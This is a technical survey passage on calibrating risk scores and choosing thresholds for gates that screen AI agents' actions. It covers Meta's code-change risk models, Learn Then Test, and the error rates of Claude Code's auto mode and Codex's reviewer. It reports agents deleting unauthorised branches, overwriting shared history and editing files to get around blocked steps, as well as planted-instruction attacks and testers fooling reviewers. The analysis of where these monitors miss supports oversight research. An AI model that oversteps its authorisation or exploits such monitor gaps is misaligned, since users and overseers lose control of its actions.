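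Meta has tested numeric scores on far more changes. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) trained language models on past code changes labelled by whether each had caused a severe fault, then calculated a risk score from the probabilities of the two labels. The test set had 181,052 ordinary changes and 305 that caused severe faults. The 10% of changes that the best model scored as riskiest contained 42% of the faults, compared with 28% for the company's existing statistical model. A separate classifier caught only 23% when it used internal representations from a version of the same language model that had not been trained on past faults.

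Even in that riskiest tenth, only about 1 change in 140 caused a severe fault. A model can therefore rank changes usefully even though nearly all the changes it ranks as risky turn out harmless. Once Meta uses the score to block risky changes, the problem of missing outcomes returns, because developers have to wait, seek an exception, or revise the change, and a revised change is no longer the one the model rated.

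*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga et al., 2026) describes a later system that can approve changes without human review, including many written by AI agents. Most changes must pass fixed rules, have a low enough risk score, and receive a confidence rating of at least 8 out of 10 from a language-model reviewer. Harm was less common among the more than 535,000 changes the system reviewed than among other changes, but how much less depends on the measure: the rate of production incidents was one-fiftieth as high, and the rate at which engineers undid changes was one-third as high. Adams and colleagues note that engineers fix some faults without recording an incident and undo some changes only as a precaution.

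The other changes were also riskier to begin with, and the results don't show how often harm followed at each score. A study of agent actions would need that breakdown and a lot of data. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of changes that cause outages at about two in a thousand. If agents' actions did harm at that rate, researchers would need to follow about 50,000 executed actions to observe 100 harmful ones.

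## Can ratings be recalibrated, and do thresholds carry over to new settings?

Recalibration corrects a rater's scores without changing the rater. An operator collects ratings for a sample of past actions labelled harmful or harmless, fits a map from raw ratings to probabilities of harm, freezes the map, and tests it on labelled actions not used in the fitting. Without that test, a map that only fits the noise in a small sample would look accurate.

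### Fitting the map

Suppose a rater has given 1,000 labelled actions only three different scores.

| Raw rating | Actions | Harmful | Isotonic regression | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 700 | 7 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 200 | 10 | 5% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 100 | 30 | 30% | 29% |

Isotonic regression picks the map *g* that minimises the squared error

Σᵢ (*y*ᵢ − *g*(*s*ᵢ))²

on the condition that *g* never falls as the rating *s* rises. Here *y*ᵢ is 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one. The observed rates in the table already rise with the rating, so the map simply returns them. If another 100 actions rated 0.6 had included only 3 harmful ones, the rates would be out of order (5%, then 3%). Isotonic regression would then pool the two groups and give both 13/300, or about 4.3%.

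Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with two parameters:

*g*(*s*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* × logit(*s*) + *b*))), where logit(*s*) = ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)).

Software chooses the *a* and *b* that make the observed labels most probable, here about 1.38 and −2.80. The negative *b* lowers all the ratings, and *a* controls how far apart they are. Temperature scaling is the special case with *b* = 0 and *a* = 1/*T*. It can pull extreme ratings towards the middle, but it leaves 0.5 unchanged, so it can't correct a rater whose scores are all too high.

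Suppose a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is 0.091. The gate would stop all 1,000 actions if it used the raw ratings, but only the 100 actions rated 0.8 if it used either corrected version. Those 100 include 30 of the 47 harmful actions.

Recalibration can't prevent the other 17 harmful actions from running. Three distinct raw scores give at most three probabilities, so the 10 harmful actions rated 0.5 still get the same probability as the 190 harmless ones with that rating. An increasing map also can't move a harmful action rated 0.5 above a harmless one rated 0.8. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that a strictly increasing map leaves the AUROC unchanged. Isotonic regression can create ties, which may change the AUROC slightly, but it never reverses the order of a pair.

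### How well recalibration works on familiar cases

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested how well six open-weight models from 2024 or earlier judged whether about 1,400 texts were harmful. All six were overconfident. Fitting one temperature per model on half of the texts cut the expected calibration error (ECE) on the other half by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The verdicts stayed the same because the cut-off was 0.5, and temperature scaling doesn't move ratings across 0.5. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, still wrongly flagged 85% of the harmless texts. Temperature scaling can change decisions when the threshold is far from 0.5. At *T* = 3, a raw rating of 0.05 becomes 0.27, which is above a threshold of 0.091.

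The best result on agent actions comes from *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026), which scored the risk of agents' plans before any tool ran. Platt scaling on 60 labelled plans cut the ECE about 6.5-fold, to 0.013. However, the scorer was a logistic regression on nine features of the plan, such as its length and whether it contained an irreversible step, rather than a language model. The plans were synthetic, and the fitting and test cases came from the same nine templates, so this is close to a best case. Isotonic regression had a slightly better Brier score (0.038 against 0.041), but Hossain and colleagues chose Platt scaling because isotonic regression can overfit such a small sample.

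Calibration made little difference to which plans their system caught. Fixed rules did most of the detection, and the system caught the same share of unsafe plans at every threshold they tried. The score mainly determined whether the system blocked a plan or asked the user about it.

Tuning a score to find more of the dangerous actions can make its calibration worse. *STARS* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used rules rather than a language model to rate calls to the add-on skills that agents install. Adding a score for what the skill could do to one for the request and its context increased the share of all high-risk calls that fell in the top-rated tenth from 10.5% to 11.8%, but the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.216 to 0.277. Random selection would have found 10%, so neither the original nor the combined score ranked these calls well. The ECE is also hard to interpret because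 the scores were compared with a number based on an "allow", "escalate" or "block" label and a heuristic, not with observed harm.

In the same study, two versions of the combined score ranked the test calls equally well, but the system's results depended heavily on the thresholds. With one pair of thresholds, it blocked no harmless calls and caught 2.5% of the malicious ones. With another, it blocked 15.3% of harmless calls and caught 23.8% of malicious ones.

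### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

An operator may care less about exact probabilities than about limiting the share of harmful actions among those that run. Learn Then Test is a statistical method for choosing a threshold that meets such a limit. The operator sets the limit, α, and the acceptable chance, δ, of choosing a threshold that breaks it.

1. Before looking at the labels, the operator lists candidate thresholds from strict to loose. The first should be loose enough to let a fair number of actions run.
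2. For the first threshold, the operator counts the labelled actions rated below it (*N*) and the harmful ones among them (*K*).
3. Software computes the chance of seeing *K* or fewer harmful actions if the true share were exactly α:

   *p* = Σ from *k* = 0 to *K* of C(*N*, *k*) × α^*k* × (1 − α)^(*N* − *k*).

4. If *p* is at most δ, the threshold passes and the operator tests the next one. At the first failure, the operator stops and uses the loosest threshold that passed. If none passed, the gate stops everything.

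Suppose α is 5% and δ is 10%. If a threshold lets 100 labelled actions run and 2 are harmful, the observed share is 2%, which is below α. The threshold still fails because a true share of 5% would produce 2 or fewer harmful actions 11.8% of the time, which is above δ. With only 1 harmful action, *p* would be 3.7% and the threshold would pass.

In their October 2026 study, Messoudi and Mansar compared this method with two simpler ones. The naive method treats the scores as probabilities and sets the threshold equal to the limit. The empirical method picks the most permissive threshold that meets the limit on the labelled cases. The six datasets contained prompts, records of agent runs, and search results. Each method was tested on 47 combinations of model and dataset at six limits from 5% to 50%, which gave 282 settings per method. The table covers the settings in which the method chose a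 threshold and let at least one test case through.

| Method | Settings | Limit exceeded | Average excess (points) | Largest excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 250 | 42.0% | 7.1 | 73.3 |
| Empirical | 209 | 51.7% | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Learn Then Test | 153 | 7.8% | 0.1 | 3.5 |

The empirical method failed about half the time because it picks a threshold that puts the share on the labelled cases close to the limit. The share on new cases is then about as likely to land above the limit as below it. When the method failed, it usually exceeded the limit only slightly, while the naive method could exceed it by a huge amount.

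Learn Then Test is safer partly because it often selects no threshold. It found none acceptable in 129 of the 282 settings, and at the 5% limit it found an acceptable one for only 10 of the 47 combinations. On the agent runs, with a limit of 15%, it found thresholds for three of the seven models. With its threshold, OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna let through 55.7% of the safe runs, and a small model trained on similar cases let through 89.3%. About half the runs in that test were unsafe. An operator whose agents rarely do harm would want a much lower limit, such as 0.1%, and would again need thousands of harm-free actions to show that a threshold meets it.

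Separate guarantees for each tool need still more labels. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many labelled outputs an operator needs to certify that at most 10% of the outputs a gate lets through are wrong. With a true error rate of 5%, the operator needs 179 for an 80% chance of certification. To certify 50 tools at once, the operator needs 450 for each tool, and if the true error rate is 9%, that rises to 13,407. In the paper's test on tool calls by Qwen2.5-14B, which measured correctness rather than harm, the gate could let everything through with a 30% error limit but almost nothing with a 10% limit.

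The guarantee assumes that the labelled actions and the later ones are independent draws from the same population. If the agent gets a new tool or an attacker finds a new trick, the assumption no longer holds.

### When only the harm rate changes

The simplest kind of change has an exact correction. Suppose the operator fitted the map where a share π of actions was harmful, and the share is now π′. If harmful actions still get the same spread of ratings as before, and so do harmless ones, Bayes' rule gives the new probability *p*′ from the old one:

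*p*′ / (1 − *p*′) = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)].

A calibrated rating of 0.5 has odds of 1. If the harm rate falls from 10% (odds of 1/9) to 1% (odds of 1/99), the formula divides the rating's odds by 11. The new odds are 1/11, which is a probability of 1/12, or about 0.08. With a threshold of 0.091, the gate should have stopped this action before but should now let it run. The correction is larger for a map fitted on a test set in which half the actions are harmful. At a harm rate of 1%, that map's rating of 0.9 should also be corrected to about 0.08.

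The correction changes the probabilities but not the ranking. The best rater for one harm rate may not be the best for another. In Hu's test, OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful texts but wrongly flagged about 10% of the harmless ones. If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, it is the best of the six models when at most 5% of texts are harmful, but a poor choice when half of them are.

Correcting for a new harm rate can also reduce how much the gate lets through. Priye and colleagues simulated this with a system that routes users' requests, with a target of at least 90% correct among the requests it answered. When the share of requests outside the system's scope rose to 30%, only 75.3% of answered requests were correct with the old threshold. Reweighting the calibration data to match the new mix raised this to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests.

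### When the kinds of action change

Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can guarantee calibration in a new setting without labels from that setting or an assumption about how the settings are related. Their argument applies when, for example, an agent starts running database commands, a new kind of action for it, and the rater gives every command a 0.5. These commands do harm 25% of the time at one company and 75% of the time at another. The ratings and the old labelled actions are identical at both companies, so any method that uses only those must produce the same probability for both. That probability is off by at least 0.25 at one of them.

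Afrin and Shihab also tested how often corrections fitted in one domain fail in another. They used stated probabilities that an answer was correct, taken from eight small open-weight models in eight domains, including mathematics, summarisation and code. They then counted how often the transferred correction gave a worse Brier score than no correction.

| Correction | Labels from the new domain | Made worse |
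|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling from one old domain | 0 | 34% |
| The same, plus an estimated correction for the new share of correct answers | 0 | 49% |
| Temperature scaling from one old domain | 0 | 13% |
| Platt scaling in the new domain | 16 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling in the new domain | 16 | 9% |

In the second row, an operator treats a change of domain as if only the base rate had changed. The first and third rows suggest that a one-parameter correction carries over better than a two-parameter one, perhaps because Platt's *b* reflects the old domain's base rate.

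These models' initial probabilities were very poor, so almost any correction helped. Even with the best correction, their average Brier score was about 0.24, hardly better than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started with a better score, 0.232. Platt scaling fitted on other domains worsened its score by 0.052 on average, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new domain improved it by the same amount. A correction fitted on other domains may therefore make a good rater's probabilities less accurate.

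If 1% of actions are harmful, an operator of a gate who labels 16 random actions has an 85% chance of getting no harmful ones. The operator would therefore have to include harmful actions deliberately and then use the prevalence formula to correct for this.

Thresholds tend to carry over less well than rankings. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) used 20 domains to test a detector that reads a small model's internal activations. The AUROC was nearly as high in a new domain as in the original one. A threshold set for 5% false alarms typically gave 7% in a new domain, but at least 26% in the worst twentieth of cases. After Platt scaling, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.023 in the original domain and 0.156 in others. *CorrectGuard* (2026), in which models estimated whether a security filter's decisions were right, reports a similar result. The AUROC stayed high on unfamiliar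 datasets, but the best ECE was 0.206.

A change of format can be enough to stop a threshold from carrying over. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a guardrail based on text similarity. One threshold raised no alarms on 192 legitimate replies from each of two agents, but when the request templates and source formats changed, it raised alarms on 7.8% of one agent's replies and 35.9% of the other's. For one of the agents, adopting that threshold had also cut the number of real problems detected from 11 of 19 to 1.

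A threshold can carry over from one setting to another but fail in the other direction. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) set thresholds to keep errors in accepted steps of mathematical reasoning at 5%. The threshold set on plain arithmetic gave an error rate of 14.8% on word problems, while the one set on word problems gave 5.1% on arithmetic.

A safety margin helps thresholds carry over to new settings. *CARE: A Conformal Safety Layer for Medical Summarization* (2026), which is unrelated to the command gate called CARE, used Learn Then Test to limit omissions from summaries. Its thresholds stayed within the 15% limit in 19 of 20 transfers between datasets because they had started well below it. After transfer, the formal guarantee no longer applied and the thresholds were no longer efficient.

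### When the model changes

An operator may have to replace the model even if nothing else changes. In his essay study, Sunkavalli also compared five pairs of older and newer models that scored the Portuguese essays from 0 to 1,000.

| Update | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
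| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain, and they went in both directions, so an operator can't assume that newer models are stricter. Sonnet 4 became unavailable partway through the study, so an operator who relied on it would have had to switch models even if no new threshold was ready.

A change in the average is the easiest kind to fix. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had older and newer models score machine-learning research proposals, and separate three kinds of change:

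| What changes | How to detect it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The scores bunch together | More than half of the cases get the same score, or the scores hardly separate good cases from bad | Do not use the new model |
| The order changes | The two versions' rankings agree less than repeated runs of either version | Rate everything again, or keep the old model |
| Only the level shifts | More than 10% of cases cross the threshold | Recalibrate on labelled cases |

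After Mistral-Small was updated from version 3.1 to 3.2, it gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, so someone who read only the text might not have noticed. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation, and the same model's scores for code reviews did not collapse. Gemma 4 ranked the proposals differently from Gemma 3. It was also harsher on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so no single offset could correct its scores.

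The ratings shifted mainly in overall level between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The newer model was stricter, and 33% of proposals moved to the other side of the cut-off. A correction fitted on 48 reference proposals reduced this to 19%, which is still a large share of decisions.

Switching to another model can cause similar problems. *MOSS* (2026), a system that monitors search and recommendation results, used scoring instructions tuned for OpenAI's o3. With those instructions, GPT-5's AUROC fell from 0.836 to 0.528, and a Gemini model's fell from 0.856 to 0.668. Adjusting the threshold can't fix a ranking that is almost random, so the instructions need retesting too.

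### A re-testing routine

None of these version tests involved agent actions, but the checks they used would work for a gate. A reasonable routine has five parts.

1. **Treat the whole setup as one instrument.** The operator records the model version, prompt, scale, correction and threshold together. A change to any of the first three requires a new test before the gate relies on the ratings.
2. **Keep a fixed set of labelled actions.** It should include clearly safe actions, clearly dangerous ones, and several near the threshold. Zhang and Yang put the minimum at about 24 cases. In Sunkavalli's data, re-scoring 20 essays detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, but the smallest change needed about 100.
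3. **Rate this set again before every change, and also on a schedule.** A provider may alter a model without changing its name. Rating each action several times shows how much of a difference is only jitter. The operator then looks for bunched scores, a changed order and a shifted level, in that order. Zhang and Yang's version of this audit takes about 200 calls.
4. **Refit the correction if only the level has shifted.** A small set goes a long way. In Sunkavalli's study, subtracting each model's average error reduced the typical error from 191 points to 167 with 10 human-scored essays, and only to 160 with 100.
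5. **Label fresh actions whenever the agent gets a new tool, a new group of users or a new kind of task.** Until there are enough labels to choose a threshold, the gate should send these actions to a person.

The fifth part is necessary because re-rating a fixed set of actions can detect only changes in the rater. If a team stops keeping local copies of its branches, deleting a remote branch becomes more dangerous, but neither the command nor its rating changes. The added danger can be detected only from new outcomes, which may take a long time. When Priye and colleagues simulated a small change of this kind, affecting 2.5% of cases, their monitor detected it within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

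## How well do gates built on these ratings work?

Turan ran the most direct test of a numeric threshold, using 125 coding actions chosen to be hard. Of these, 54 are ambiguous, such as installing a package, 23 are disguised or adversarial, and 16 look alarming, although 12 of those are harmless. Turan labelled 42 actions as safe, 52 as needing approval, and 31 as needing to be blocked, and counted the last two groups, 83 actions in total, as dangerous. Fixed rules scored the clear cases, and Claude Haiku, a small model, rated the rest from 0 to 100. Turan then applied a range of thresholds to the same scores.

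With a threshold of 35, the gate stopped 26% of the safe actions, and with a threshold of 10 it stopped 88%. To catch every dangerous action, it had to stop about 100% of the safe ones. But that last figure can depend on a single action. If Haiku had rated 82 dangerous actions 90 and one 0, the gate would have had to stop everything to catch that one.

The threshold with the lowest total penalty for Haiku's ratings was 0, which also means stopping every action. This follows largely from the penalties Turan chose and the mix of actions. Letting through one action that the gate should have blocked adds 50, while stopping all 42 safe actions adds only 42. In everyday use, harmless actions far outnumber dangerous ones. With 10,000 harmless actions, a gate that stopped 88% of them would add 8,800, as much as 176 of the worst misses, so a higher threshold would probably give a lower total.

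A stronger model helped a little. Turan let increasing shares of the actions run, lowest ratings first, and averaged the share of those actions that were dangerous. The result was 0.373 for Haiku and 0.351 for the larger Claude Sonnet, where lower is better. A random order would score about 0.66 on this set and a perfect order about 0.30, so Sonnet closed more than a quarter of the gap between Haiku and a perfect order. Sonnet's lowest-loss threshold was still only 10, which let very few actions run.

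All of these figures depend on one author's labels. To see how disputable the labels were, Turan had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, but used no human reviewers. Agreement among the three was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, including at least 45 of the 83 that Turan counted as dangerous.

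### A rating inside a larger system

The gpt-5-mini score is only one of several parts of the system that Pan and colleagues built. They tested the system on Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents. Across four models, the system reduced the share of successful attacks from 77% to 45% when the attack was in the user's prompt, and from 49% to 30% when it was in a tool's output. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before.

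It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from the ratings. Pan and colleagues removed other parts of the system one at a time, but never the language model's score. For GPT-5.2, with the attack in the prompt, 48% of attacks succeeded against the full system, 81% without the shared budget, and 72% when the system estimated a step's risk from one sampled outcome instead of 200. The fixed rules can also put an action over budget before the model's score is included. If they classify an irreversible action as critical, they count at least 26.4 against the budget, which is 20 for a whole task.

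In another test, Pan and colleagues randomly changed 10% of the scores. The attack success rate rose only slightly, from 45.2% to 45.6%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 63.6% to 59.4%. They attribute this robustness to the sampling, which averages out single errors. Another possible explanation is that the scores do little to stop attacks. The rater's prompt has an optional slot for the attacker's goal, which a rater in real use would not know.

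The paper reports a false-positive rate of 36.7% and a false-negative rate of 3.9% for GPT-4o on AgentDojo. These figures match the share of ordinary tasks that the agent failed and the share of attacks that succeeded, so they are not the rater's error rates. The same table lists a false-positive rate of 43.3% for an agent with no defence, even though that agent had nothing that could raise an alarm.

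### Claude Code's two stages

The most widely used gates return a verdict instead of a number. Claude Code's auto mode lets read-only actions and edits inside the project run unchecked. A rater judges most other actions from the user's messages and the tool calls alone. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no. If it flags an action, a second stage reads the same input, reasons about it and makes the final decision. Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of actions:

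| Measure and test set | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by employees | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cancels about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but it also lets through about 11% of the dangerous real actions that the first stage caught. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 dangerous real actions, so its 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%.

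The two stages' prompts are identical except for the final instruction, which tells the first stage to err on the side of blocking and the second to reason carefully. These instructions act as the threshold, but they are harder to adjust than a number. An engineer can use stored ratings to calculate the effect of lowering a numeric threshold from 50 to 45, but has to test a new instruction to find out how far it moves the two error rates. The stages also differ in more than their threshold, since the second stage also reasons.

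Whether the second stage is worthwhile depends on how rare dangerous actions are. If 1 action in 1,000 were dangerous, the second stage would prevent about 8,100 false alarms and add about 10 misses per 100,000 actions. It would then be worthwhile unless a miss were at least about 780 times as bad as a false alarm. A miss could plausibly be that much worse, because a false alarm usually makes the agent retry once, while a miss may make a colleague lose a month's work. But without the second stage, the false-alarm rate would be 8.5%, and a session would reach auto mode's limit of 20 denials after about 235 harmless actions.

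In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the rater identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. In one case, a user asked for a proposed code change to be tidied ("clean up the PR"), and the rater took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. A better estimate of the possible damage would not have prevented these misses. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by changing the prompt, but every change did more harm than good.

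### Codex's reviewer

OpenAI's Codex runs its agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment where the agent can edit the project and run local commands but, by default, can't use the network. Only requests to go beyond the sandbox reach the reviewer. Deleting a remote branch needs the network, so the reviewer would normally see it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the proportions with 10,000 actions from internal use, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and asked the user after the other three.

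On a sample of real requests that users had approved, the reviewer approved 99.1%. The other 0.9% were false alarms if the users were right, but people approve almost everything, so a few of those denials may have been correct. On synthetic cases of an agent going too far, the reviewer denied 90.3%. It denied 99.3% of actions caused by planted instructions when these involved running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data. When Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and data tampering, the figure fell to 90.2%. They explain that the reviewer mostly allowed the additional cases because it judged them not serious enough to deny, and that researchers often agreed, so some of these misses are disagreements about where the threshold should be.

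The first version of the reviewer, which used a numeric threshold of 80, also denied an action if the review timed out or its output was unreadable, according to *Add guardian approval MVP*. A later version used four named levels instead of a numeric score, according to the blog post *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals* (2026). Low and medium actions may run if the policy allows them, high ones need enough authorisation from the user, and critical ones never run. This separates risk from permission better than a single score does, because the user's consent can determine whether a high-risk action runs without changing its rating.

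Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands. According to OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, the reviewer never evaluates routine actions inside the sandbox, so its error rates do not cover any harm done there.

### Ambiguous requests

An outside test of auto mode found far more misses. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel jobs, restart services or remove stored files. Each request authorised certain targets but not similar ones nearby. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempted 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 unauthorised actions, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%), and blocked 22 of the 111 authorised ones.

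Part of the problem was that auto mode does not check edits to project files. Such edits made up 93 of the actions, and 51 of them were unauthorised. For instance, when an agent could not find the usual command for removing stored files, it edited the file that listed them. Among the 160 actions that the rater did check, the miss rate was still 70.3%.

The rater blocked about 30% of the unauthorised actions it evaluated and about 32% of the authorised ones, so on this test a block was almost no evidence of whether an action was authorised. A different threshold would probably not have helped. The result varied by task. When agents cancelled jobs, auto mode blocked 15 of 32 unauthorised actions and only 6 of 57 authorised ones. Retries also inflated the false alarms, because agents often repeated a blocked command and each attempt counted.

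The branch tasks resemble the case of the programmer who asks for a clean-up. All 32 actions were git commands, which the rater sees. The rater missed 17 of 22 unauthorised actions and blocked 2 of 10 authorised ones. Ji and colleagues observed that it rarely flagged commands that deleted one named branch belonging to somebody else, but was more suspicious of commands that deleted several remote branches at once. This suggests that it was judging the size of the action more than whether it was authorised. It could not see the output of earlier commands, so it may often have lacked the information to do better.

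### Auto mode against human approval

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives much better figures. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and missed only 6 that testers had refused.

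The testers were not working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose. Anthropic also reports no false-alarm rate for this test, and a gate that blocked every command would have scored 100%. But users approve 97% of prompts in ordinary use, so the gap is too large for either point to account for it.

A comparison of real sessions supports the same conclusion but is weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The harm ratings also came from a model, which used a scale from 0 to 10 with 7 as the cut-off for serious harm.

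Tests of a gate have to separate its effect from the agent's own resistance to attacks. In another test, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude models with planted instructions succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average without any gate, so the agents' own resistance accounts for nearly all of that result. The reviewer made more difference for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where 19.0% of attempts succeeded with full access and 5.8% with the reviewer.

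### Why the error rates differ so much

| Gate and test | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, real actions that went too far | 17% | 0.4%, on ordinary work |
| Auto mode, ambiguous requests | 81% | 20% |
| Auto mode, clearly dangerous commands | 11% | not reported |
| Codex, synthetic actions that went too far | 9.7% | about 0.9%, on real requests |

Miss rates vary between tests mainly because the cases differ in difficulty. Suppose a gate misses 5% of obvious dangers and 70% of ambiguous ones. It will miss 11.5% of the dangerous actions in a test where 90% of them are obvious, and 37.5% in a test where half are. False alarm rates vary for a similar reason. Most ordinary tool calls are plainly harmless, whereas Ji and colleagues placed every authorised target beside a forbidden one. They stress that their 81% is not comparable with the 17% that Anthropic reported.

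The measured miss rate also depends on how researchers find dangerous actions. Anthropic's 52 came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and a rater may be more likely to overlook those as well, which would make 17% too low.

The gate also changed between tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic cases in a two-week pilot. Anthropic then gave the rater more context, including whether a code repository is public, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The test by Ji and colleagues dates from April 2026, so its figures may be out of date.

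Sometimes a dangerous action and a safe one give the rater the same input, and then no threshold can separate them. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 pairs of tasks with the same request and the same command. In one task of each pair, the program that the command starts also destroys a file. TS-Guard, a rater with a threshold of 0.5, blocked the command in 8.8% of the dangerous tasks and 8.8% of the safe ones. Auto mode, with GPT-5.6 Luna as its rater, blocked 3.9% of each.

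Wu and colleagues solved this by running each command in an isolated copy of the project and showing the rater what had changed. With this information, the gate blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and blocked only 1.0% of the safe tasks. Without it, the same rater blocked 61.8% of the safe tasks. The method works only for effects that the gate can contain and undo. For example, it could record an attempt to delete a remote branch, but not how the deletion would affect colleagues.

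Some tests count blocked actions, and others count tasks that ended in harm. On SABER, a set of 682 coding tasks that Wu and colleagues also used, 14.8% of tasks ended in harm with auto mode and 19.7% with no gate. Most tasks ended without harm even with no gate, so 14.8% is not the share of harmful actions that auto mode missed. The agents with and without the gate also ran in different software, so the gate may not account for the whole difference.

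### Run, ask or block

A three-way gate runs actions rated below a lower threshold, blocks those at or above an upper one, and asks a person about the rest. *RADAR at Meta* (2026), a blog post about Codex, proposes such a gate for a confidence score, with approval above 0.9, a human decision between 0.7 and 0.9, and a block below 0.7. The operator would still have to test these round numbers.

If the ratings are calibrated probabilities, the costs determine both thresholds. When the probability of harm is *p*, running the action has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss, blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_alarm, and asking a person who always decides correctly costs C_ask. If a miss costs 100, a false alarm 10 and a question 1, running has the lowest expected cost when *p* is below 0.01, blocking when *p* is above 0.9, and asking in between.

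This changes if people don't read the question. Suppose they approve every harmless action but catch only 13.6% of the dangerous ones, like the testers in Anthropic's study. The expected cost of asking is then C_ask + *p* × 0.864 × C_miss, and asking has the lowest expected cost only when *p* is between about 0.074 and 0.093. Outside that range, the gate should allow or block the action without asking.

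Asking more often can also make people less careful. Turan simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 questions and then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer was asked about all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer was asked about 64% of the actions. That result follows from the assumed fatigue, but Anthropic's testers did show a decline, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Real reviewers may therefore start far below the perfect reliability Turan assumed.

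When the ratings are not calibrated, an operator can set the middle band from measured jitter. The operator first tunes a single threshold θ on labelled actions, then rates actions near θ many times with an identical prompt and calculates the standard deviation σ of repeated ratings of the same action. The gate asks about any action rated within 1.64σ of θ. If jitter is normally distributed, an action whose average rating is at or above θ will run without a question at most 5% of the time.

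With θ = 50 and σ = 5, the band is about 42 to 58. If the branch deletion's ratings average 50, a gate with one threshold randomly runs it about half the time and blocks it the rest. The three-way gate asks the programmer about 90% of the time. Averaging four independent ratings halves σ and narrows the band to 46 to 54, but takes four times as many calls.

This formula fails if a rater uses only a few numbers. A rater that switches between 40 and 70 for the same action never lands in the band from 42 to 58. The operator can instead record how often each number the rater uses is followed by a rerun on the other side of the threshold. The operator can then ask about every action whose number has a crossing rate above, say, 5%.

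A gate that returns verdicts can use disagreement between runs as its middle band. Auto mode could similarly ask the user whenever its first stage flags an action and its second stage clears it. On Anthropic's figures, that would mean about 810 questions per 10,000 harmless tool calls. A user who answered every question correctly would cut the share of dangerous actions missed from 17% to 6.6%, but one who caught only 13.6% of the dangerous actions they were asked about would cut it to just under 16%.

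No published study appears to have tested a gate whose middle band is based on the measured variation between repeated ratings. Such a band would catch only unstable ratings. If a rater gives a destructive command a low rating of 10 every time because it can't see what the command's program does, the gate will always let the command run without asking.
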